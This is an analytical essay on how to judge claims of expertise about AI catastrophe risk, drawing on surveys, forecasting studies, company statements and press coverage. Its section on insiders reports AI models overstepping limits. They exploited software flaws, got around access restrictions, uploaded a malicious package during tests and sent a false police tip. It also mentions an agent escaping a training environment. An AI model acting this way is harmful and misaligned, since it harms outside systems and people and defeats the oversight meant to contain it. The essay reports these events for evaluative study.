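A second letter, five days after the first, did concern the danger to humanity. Forty-two mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expresses "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and states that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao supported it but could not be one of the 42 because he had collaborated with the industry. The mathematician Ben Green explained the letter's purpose in a guest post on Tao's blog, Green (2026), *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*. He wrote that people often dismiss warnings about AI as company hype, and that mathematicians can see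 for themselves how fast the systems are improving.

This is a better way to pool reputations than collecting the most famous names. The signatories ruled out one obvious source of bias and relied on what they had observed in their own field. Those observations support the first premise in the table, that companies will build systems more capable than people, but they give much less support to the other three, on which a fellow who studies viruses or international relations might know more.

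Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported that the signatories, who by then numbered almost 200, wanted the Royal Society to declare an emergency. A declaration would have put the whole academy's reputation behind one discipline's judgement. By November the response was apparently a conference, and Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubted that the signatories had this in mind. A conference is slower and attracts less publicity, but if the Society invites people who know about the other premises, its eventual opinion will be worth more than another list of signatories.

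## How surveys and forecasting studies decide who is an expert

An open letter shows only who agreed to sign it. Survey researchers can do better by writing to a list of people and counting all the answers, including those from people who see no danger. But to draw up the list, they have to decide who counts as an expert. When a headline reports that experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at 5%, a different list might have produced a figure a tenth as large.

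### Authors of AI papers

The best-known 5% figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 its staff wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues analysed the 2,778 replies in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

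This entry rule leaves the choice of experts to the reviewers who accept papers for those venues. The reviewers judge whether a paper is good AI research, so the rule selects people who can do such research, whether or not they have considered how AI might cause a disaster. Only about 10% of the respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

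Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting, and two of the survey's results support the warning. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and together they gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others answered the same question about every occupation, and together they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the second date should hardly be later than the first.

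The answers about extinction were steadier. The 2023 survey worded the question four ways, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other (AI Impacts, 2025, *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*). None of the four was about extinction alone. Three also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and one was about extremely bad outcomes, with extinction as an example. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. Reporting the result as "a 5% risk of extinction" therefore claims more than the respondents did.

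### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament shows the effect of an entry rule more directly, because two groups answered the same questions over the same months. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the two groups often agreed about near-term AI developments but still disagreed about extinction.

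The superforecasters had qualified by forecasting other things accurately, and the specialists through their work. The specialists ranged from well-published AI researchers to think-tank generalists who study threats to human existence. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Writers who quote the tournament can easily confuse which group said what. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, write that forecasters in the tournament estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, but that estimate came from the specialists. The participants whom most readers would call forecasters gave an estimate about one-eighth as high.

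### People chosen for their answers

In April and May 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people to find out why the two sides disagreed. They chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and given good reasons. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project, recommended some of this second group.

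The sceptics and the concerned group each estimated the probability of a catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. After eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

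These medians are useful as evidence about what the disagreement depends on, but not as a measure of expert opinion, because the organisers selected people for holding roughly those views. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable over the next thousand years. They differed greatly about speed. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

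The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would show that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Many sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. Publishing at a machine learning conference or forecasting elections well does not show that someone has picked the better starting point.

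### Broader panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel that answers new questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers looked for four kinds of expert: computer scientists with many citations or highly rated conference papers, economists who had written about technology or belonged to an established panel, people in the AI industry who had contributed to leading models, and research staff at institutions prominent in AI policy. They also invited everyone on *TIME*'s 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined, and let invited experts recommend others. In total, 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys.

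These rules deliberately pick the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. In Goldman's terms, the panel is a sample of reputational experts. This is a sensible way to find out what officials are likely to hear. The organisers also pay prizes for accuracy, so in time they will learn which members deserve to be heard on questions where forecasts can be checked against events.

The four kinds of expert gave similar answers to the early questions, about how fast AI would advance and spread. The rule for admitting experts seems to matter much less for such questions than for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's estimates from May and June 2026 of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if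 AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Even the 10% estimate is lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI specialists gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The panel's wider membership may not be the whole reason, because its estimates came after four more years of news.

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. Each estimated the likelihood and severity only of risks within their own expertise, so the study in effect had 24 overlapping panels. The experts estimated that, without further measures, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

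Specialists did not always exaggerate their own subject. When all the experts named the three kinds of risk that concerned them most, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth. It ranked only 20th for severity, as rated by people who knew the subject.

| Who counted as an expert | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, or 10% on one wording |
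| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 11 people chosen as concerned, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | Median 20% |
| 11 people chosen as sceptical, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | Median 0.12% |
| Members of the four-group panel, 2026 | More than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
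| Delphi experts on dangerous capabilities, 2025 | Over a million deaths, a loss above $100 billion or comparable harm by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The last figure looks the most alarming mainly because the outcome is the least extreme. A financial loss of just over $100 billion would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study. The Forecasting Research Institute treats the same loss as a smaller-scale event, and its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with a loss that large or at least 50 deaths. The median superforecaster gave a higher figure, 70%, so superforecasters are not optimistic about everything involving AI.

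The Delphi figure is also a mean, which a few very high answers can raise. In the 2023 project, the sceptics' final mean was 0.46%, nearly four times their median.

### Who enters the field and who replies

AI specialists and superforecasters disagree widely, and treating people who study AI risk full time as the real experts would not resolve the disagreement, because few people would choose that career unless the danger already worried them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 young AI researchers think catastrophe is a serious possibility. If 30% of those 200 and 3% of the other 800 go into AI safety, the field gains 60 worried members and 24 unworried ones. In a survey, 71% of these specialists would then report being worried, even if none of them had learned anything since choosing a career.

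The same career choices also lower the share of worried people among the researchers who kept building AI systems. Of these 916 researchers, 140 (15%) are worried, compared with 20% of the original 1,000. People who build AI also have reasons to hope that their work is harmless, and many have never studied the arguments that it is harmful. Surveying both groups together would remove the effect of career choice, but it would only measure the 20% who were worried before anyone had studied the question.

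People who choose a field because its subject worries them can still become experts in it. Doctors who specialise in epidemics presumably think epidemics are important, and they then learn from outbreaks which of their fears were justified. Specialists in AI risk can similarly learn from experience about parts of their subject, such as how models behave in tests, but not about how often AI catastrophes happen. Some specialists may also leave the field because they find the arguments weak, which would make those who remain look more united than the evidence warrants.

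Surveys also select for people who are willing to reply. Of the people Murphy and colleagues invited, 14% had ties to effective altruism, broadly defined to include anyone working on AI safety, compared with 28% of those who answered. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. These figures imply that people with ties to effective altruism were roughly 2.4 times as likely as others to take part, while staff of leading AI companies were only about 40% as likely as others.

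Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to the answers of overrepresented groups, and their results on AI progress hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting assumes that the company employees who answered think like those who did not. If the busiest or least interested employees did not answer and hold different views, weighting the other employees' answers cannot reveal those views.

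AI Impacts tried to avoid a biased sample by paying respondents and leaving risk out of its invitation, which described the topic as "the future of AI progress". It got answers from 15% of the people it contacted. Among respondents who had thought only a little or very little about smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety cannot have produced the result. This is the best evidence against a biased sample that any of these surveys offers, but researchers who find the whole subject foolish may still have ignored the email. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts let people explain why they were declining. Of the twelve who did, two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

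### Whether sceptics have just not heard the arguments

Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research, not from disagreement with it. If he is right, a survey of AI researchers should give more weight to those who know the arguments. His main evidence is that respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence, a concept unfamiliar to most of his sample, were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

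The first correlation is weak, at −0.23, so familiarity with the term statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The ten or so safety researchers in the sample could have produced much of the correlation, since they were the most familiar with the field's vocabulary and nearly all rejected the idea that people overstate the risks. People can also know the idea without knowing the term. About half of all respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

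The same correlation would also appear if scepticism caused the unfamiliarity. Someone who finds their first article on AI catastrophe silly is unlikely to read ten more and learn the terminology, while someone who finds it frightening might.

If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, teaching people the arguments should change their minds. Field tested this by giving respondents one of four short texts, three of which warned about dangerous technology, and found no significant effect. Only 87 people reached that stage, so he could easily have missed a modest effect. The AI Impacts survey had far more respondents, and those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or only somewhat higher estimates than those who had thought little. The sceptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on it, learned to summarise the other side's arguments well, and still put the risk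 at 0.12% at the end. They were unusual sceptics, since they had already defended their views in a tournament, but they show that a person can understand the case for catastrophe and still reject it.

So unfamiliarity probably explains some scepticism, though not much, and Field's data fit the reverse explanation, that scepticism leads to unfamiliarity, at least as well. A critic of AI safety could make the same kind of argument against the most worried respondents, who knew slightly less about machine learning, but it would be an equally poor reason to dismiss them.

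### How to read an expert figure

The first thing to check in a report of expert opinion is the rule for who could take part, because it shows what the respondents are known to be good at. Field's paper states its rule in two ways, and the looser version accepts graduate-level coursework. Readers who imagine a panel of professors should know that such coursework may have been enough to qualify.

The response rate comes next, preferably with a comparison of those who answered and those who did not. On Murphy and colleagues' sampling lists, 11% of the policy specialists completed a survey, but only 3.5% of the industry specialists did. A large sample does not make up for a low response rate. AI Impacts reports a 4% response rate for a 2025 survey with about 4,000 respondents.

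The spread of answers matters more than the median when experts fall into separate camps. At the end of the 2023 project, the most worried sceptic gave 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group gave 2.4%. The median of all 22 estimates was therefore 2.2%, which falls between the two groups and represents neither. Simple percentages can mislead in a similar way. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, and a journalist could have written opposite headlines from their answers.

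The median is worth quoting only after the response rate and the distribution of answers. In the 2023 survey, 15% of the AI authors contacted replied. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The median was 5% on most wordings.

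## Authority that comes from working at an AI company

Staff of leading AI companies were much less likely than other specialists to answer Murphy and colleagues' survey, but journalists and officials often ask them how dangerous AI is. Their employers gave them this standing by hiring them, but being hired is mainly evidence of skill with models. A better reason to listen to them is their daily access to models and records that almost nobody else can see.

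### What only insiders can see

Until late November 2026, outsiders had no direct way to tell how fast OpenAI's base models were improving. A base model is one that has been pretrained but has not yet had the further training that makes it a useful assistant. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's scores on log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave each word or part of a word before seeing it. A model that predicts better gets a lower score.

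Cornelißen's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely continuations, and the later model's to a choice among 2.1.

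Outsiders could not have made these measurements, because OpenAI tested the models on its own private code and rarely lets anyone else use its base models. Once the scores were public, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI's researchers could follow this change for months before outsiders saw the scores.

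Insiders are also better placed to explain the change. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, some of the acceleration was catching up and may not last. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. People with OpenAI's training records could test both explanations.

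Companies also hold most of the evidence about how their models misbehave. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to get around a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. For an earlier investigation, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity, which no university or government could have done without the company's help.

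Early access to information is a strong argument for listening to insiders. Anyone estimating the risk of losing control of AI needs to know how capable the unreleased models are, how often they disobey instructions and how closely people supervise them. The staff of a frontier AI company can know all of this months before a professor does. Anthropic itself acknowledged in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in September 2026, that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI labs.

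But people who see the evidence first can still misinterpret it. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had given the tests internet access they should not have had. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept describing the targets as simulated in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that account because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs and had found that they had considerable evidence that the targets were real.

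Employees can also misjudge their own work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. One problem was a survey asking staff how they used the model, because earlier METR research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. In a 2025 METR trial, for example, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had worked 19% more slowly.

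### What company leaders observed and what they predicted

When company leaders speak publicly, they often mix what they have seen with what they expect or want. The table separates the three for five statements from autumn 2026.

| Speaker | Observed | Predicted or proposed | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind, October | Progress inside his company | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years | The outcome, later |
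| Pachocki, OpenAI, 22 November | Loss of 13 models | A possible avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027; common limits for all labs | The trend in the published scores |
| Legg, Google DeepMind, 25 November | Progress inside his company | A 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 | The outcome, later |
| Altman and Brockman, OpenAI, 30 November | An AI agent's escape from a training environment, and a pause that followed | Agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | The pause, if OpenAI opens its records |
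| Kaplan, Anthropic, 4 December | Loss of Anthropic's models | A limit based on loss alone would miss gains from reinforcement learning | The published curve, and his reasoning |

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they proposed that labs agree on a series of capability limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Their one reported observation was that OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". To judge how much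 the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, an outsider would need to know how long it lasted and what it delayed.

Altman and Brockman favoured perplexity as the shared measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems. A limit based on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable and push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

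Kaplan works for OpenAI's rival, but readers can test his argument against OpenAI's own figures instead of trusting him. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, and that nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training. A limit based only on loss would have allowed that progress without any new safeguards.

The two forecasts from Google DeepMind are harder to use. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis was "updating nearer and nearer" on AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg was forecasting a less demanding system, an AI agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Both men see unreleased models, which may have led Hassabis to bring his forecast closer. But outsiders don't know what he saw, so they cannot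 tell whether it would have persuaded anyone else.

Legg gave nearly the same date in a 2011 interview on LessWrong, where he put the chance of human-level AI arriving by 2028 at 50%. Google did not buy DeepMind until 2014, so he is unlikely to have chosen the date to suit Google's investors. He also made the forecast before any of today's models existed, so it depends less on his access than his job title suggests.

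### How a stake can influence a statement

A conflict of interest is a stake, financial or otherwise, that could bias a person's judgement on a question. Company leaders have several such stakes, which do not all push them toward the same message.

Shares in an AI company are worth more if people expect its models to become extremely capable soon. That gives shareholders a reason to forecast rapid progress, which sounds alarming to people who fear AI. The shares are worth less if customers think the models are unsafe or a government seems likely to ban them, so shareholders also have a reason to reassure people about their company's safeguards. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal stake, but they may care just as much about the causes that would receive the money.

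Raising money strengthens the incentive to forecast rapid progress. A company that needs billions of dollars for computing power has to explain why it cannot wait, and the expected arrival of human-level AI within a few years is a strong reason. Sceptics can have financial incentives too. Yann LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds AI models of the physical world. His argument that today's leading systems do not understand the physical world well enough to be dangerous also gives investors a reason to back his alternative. Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if governments slowed AI development.

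Regulation is more complicated, because a company may want some rules and fear others. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that shared limits would stop competitors from overtaking a cautious lab. Such limits could also protect whichever companies are ahead when they take effect. The Decoder reported that in 2023 Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever wanted strict oversight of superintelligence but warned against applying similar standards to much less capable technology. Their approach would have spared start-ups, so it was not simply a plan to burden small competitors, but it would also have spared OpenAI's own products at the time. Brockman has also given millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state regulation of AI. An official should consider that spending alongside his proposal for limits.

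Some stakes are personal rather than financial. People who have spent ten years trying to make AI safe would find it painful to conclude that the danger was never serious, and those who have spent as long building AI would find it painful to conclude that they had made the world more dangerous. This can affect the judgement of honest people in both groups.

These incentives conflict, so a reader has to consider each claim separately rather than simply raise or lower a company leader's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. A chief executive gains from announcing that powerful AI is close and from saying that the company's safeguards work, but usually loses from admitting that one recently failed.

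### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people dismiss AI companies' warnings as advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful enough to be worth buying. Others reply that no sensible company would tell customers and regulators that its product might kill them unless it believed this. Executives would give warnings in either case, so the warnings alone cannot show which explanation is right.

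Executives' statements are better evidence if they date from before the executives had an AI company to promote. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He already invested in technology companies but had no AI lab. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, is a less clear case. Clark (2018) told a US House committee that researchers, companies and policymakers should jointly develop ethical norms for AI, which could later become templates for law. Anthropic was founded three years later, but Clark already worked at OpenAI, and his general call for responsible development is compatible with almost any view about extinction.

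Acts that put a company at a disadvantage are also informative if a company that cared only about marketing would have avoided them. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's scores would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. That is a disadvantage, but the scores also show how fast OpenAI's models are improving, so a company interested only in publicity might have published them too. Anthropic's September report is harder to explain as marketing. The company admitted that its first account had been too lenient, that it had missed the problem in its checks before release, and that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs of one simulated version of the test. It also released a full transcript of the worst incident so that other researchers could dispute its interpretation.

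Even admissions can be partly self-serving. Anthropic had to notify the organisations its models had attacked, and any of them might have told the press. A company that expects exposure can benefit from publishing first. In the October report Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal impact, but it withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders could not check most of the cases. In one case that did become public, Fortune reported that Claude had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The website marked the tip as spam, which supports Anthropic's judgement about its impact, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

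Agreement between people with opposite stakes is a third kind of evidence. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are rivals, but they all benefit if investors expect powerful AI soon, so their agreement about that is weak evidence. The Fields medallists' concession about AI's mathematical ability is stronger evidence because it went against their interests. No comparable agreement exists about extinction, because LeCun and Huang, who gain if people think AI is safe, say the danger is exaggerated.

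Marketing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Altman worried about AI before he had a lab and companies have published facts that embarrass them. This shows that some of the warnings are sincere, but a founder who has believed since 2015 that AI could destroy humanity may have been wrong all along. A company that sincerely believes in the danger may also still propose a remedy that favors its own interests.

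### Staff who stay and staff who leave

Current employees have the newest information but are the least free to share it. Confidentiality agreements cover most of what would interest outsiders, and criticising an employer can end a career. Safety researchers' jobs also depend on other people thinking the danger is real. Those who own shares in their company gain from its success, even though its models worry them.

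Companies can let outside evaluators question staff in private. Anthropic signed an agreement allowing METR to investigate the cybersecurity incidents for at least eight weeks, and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In early 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

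A company can still decide what the public sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, but they no longer have to trust Anthropic alone. METR added that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

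People who resign can speak more freely, though not always as freely as they appear to. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. After the story appeared, OpenAI dropped the terms and he kept his shares.

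Kokotajlo's refusal is among the best evidence of sincerity anyone in this debate has given, because he expected to lose a large sum and had no assurance of getting it back. While the agreements were in force, outsiders could not tell from a former employee's silence about OpenAI whether that person was content or protecting their savings.

People who leave an AI company no longer have its salary or its managers, but they keep some stakes and can acquire new ones. They may still own shares they cannot easily sell. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic, a competitor, the same month. Others move to nonprofits, where they may depend on donors who own shares in AI companies. Anyone who becomes famous for a warning will also find it embarrassing to withdraw.

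People who resign in public are also not typical of their colleagues. Three employees out of 5,000 could leave with a warning whether half the staff are frightened or hardly anyone is. An anonymous staff survey could measure how many are frightened, and could also check Jacob Coxon's account of what his colleagues at Anthropic believed.

A journalist interviewing a former employee should ask whether they still own shares in the company, what they signed when they left and who pays them now. Asking which events they saw themselves also helps. Leike, for example, wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Other members of the team could confirm or deny that, whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

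### How much to discount

The likelihood ratio, used earlier for titles, also works for statements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive who had seen good evidence that human-level AI was near would announce it 90% of the time, and that one who had not would still announce it 60% of the time because investors like to hear it. The announcement has a ratio of 1.5, so it would raise a 50% chance that the executive had seen such evidence to 60%. Suppose also that a company admits to a serious safety failure half the time when one has happened, and wrongly reports one 1% of the time when none has. The admission has a ratio of 50, so it would raise a 50% chance that a failure had happened to 98%.

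A company's silence about failures is much less informative than an admission of one. With the same numbers, a company that reports no failure still has a 34% chance of having had one.

Observations that a company has disclosed and others can check, such as a transcript or a set of scores, therefore deserve the most weight. An observation that only the company can check deserves less, unless admitting it was clearly against the company's interest. Forecasts and policy proposals deserve less still when they match the speaker's interests. Outlook Business reported Pachocki's argument that labs alone cannot address the risks and that governments and companies need common safety standards. Those may well be the right policies, but his position at OpenAI is not a reason to think so, and an official should judge them on the arguments.

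When a company leader says that human-level AI is two years away, an official can discount the forecast without assuming the opposite. The official can ask what the leader has seen that outsiders have not, and whether an independent evaluator could see it too.

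## Press coverage, influence lists and podcasts

Most people hear about AI catastrophe from journalists and podcast hosts, who confer expert status on the people they choose to interview. Journalists and hosts seldom claim to have tested those people's competence. They need someone who is available and can explain the subject to an audience.

Reporters can also use a quotation in place of evidence they cannot check. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) draws on the media scholar Matt Carlson to argue that sources can assert things reporters may not, and that reporters who name the source avoid deciding whether the assertion is true. Readers may assume that the reporter checked the claim, when the reporter only trusted the source's reputation. Experts gain authority by appearing in the news, and news outlets gain authority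 by quoting them, which media scholars call "mutual legitimation."

### Whom reporters quote

For *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, examined eight months of AI coverage by six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to a company's product, initiative or announcement, according to a later summary in Nieman Lab. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

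Reporters quoted only a small group of academics. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) counted mentions since 1980 in 114 major news outlets of the 150 most-cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. Ten people received 77% of the British group's mentions, and ten received 70% of the American group's. More than half of the scholars in each group received none.

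Citations did not predict which scholars were mentioned most. The ten most-cited scholars in Britain received only 7.5% of their group's mentions, and the ten most-cited in the United States received 3.6%. Company ties were a much better predictor. The 49 scholars with them received 65% of all mentions, about nine times as many per person as the others. Company press offices may explain part of this difference, but companies also hire academics who are already famous.

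This suggests that when one leading scholar appears in the news far more often than another, readers can infer little about whose research is better. Reporters may still prefer leading scholars to obscure ones. The researchers could not test this because everyone in the sample was already among the most-cited scholars in their country.

Canadian researchers found a similar pattern when they counted Yoshua Bengio's name nearly 500 times in 344 news articles. One journalist asked them who could be better to talk about AI than the people making it. The researchers published the count shortly before Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he was famous in the press for building AI before he became famous for warning about it. The people making AI are good sources for a story about how a model works, but many others could be better for a story about whether governments will control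 AI in time.

More recent studies disagree about how far industry dominates. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. That figure includes both people whom reporters asked to judge a technology and executives quoted because the story was about their company, such as OpenAI executives in a story about a new OpenAI product.

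In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues found a more even balance in coverage by ten German newspapers and magazines from November 2022 to April 2024. Business people and scientists each accounted for 30% of the 1,247 appearances by people commenting on AI language models. Elon Musk and Sam Altman appeared most often, 33 and 32 times, but about five in six of these people appeared in only one article.

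People with practical skill in developing AI, most of them from AI and software companies, appeared as sources twice as often as people who study how the technology works. Many of the scientists discussed the ethics of AI or its effects on society. So a newspaper can quote as many professors as executives and still print few independent assessments of what AI systems can do.

Even these figures depend partly on job titles. The coders generally credited speakers from AI companies with expertise in developing AI because of their employer. The paper's example is Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Holding that job is weak evidence of knowing a great deal about the technology, though a chief executive may have that knowledge. Two coders agreed only moderately about who had which kind of expertise, and Lüders and colleagues treat those results as tentative.

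*AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024* (2026) covers the longest period of any of these studies. It draws on five newspapers, and its preliminary results suggest that the types of expert reporters use have changed over time, as have the experts' nationality and gender.

In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek et al. (2026) found that the framing of AI in elite American news media differed significantly depending on whether an article cited people directly invested in developing AI products. This group included university researchers with such a stake as well as business people, so replacing an executive with a professor does not necessarily give a reporter an independent source.

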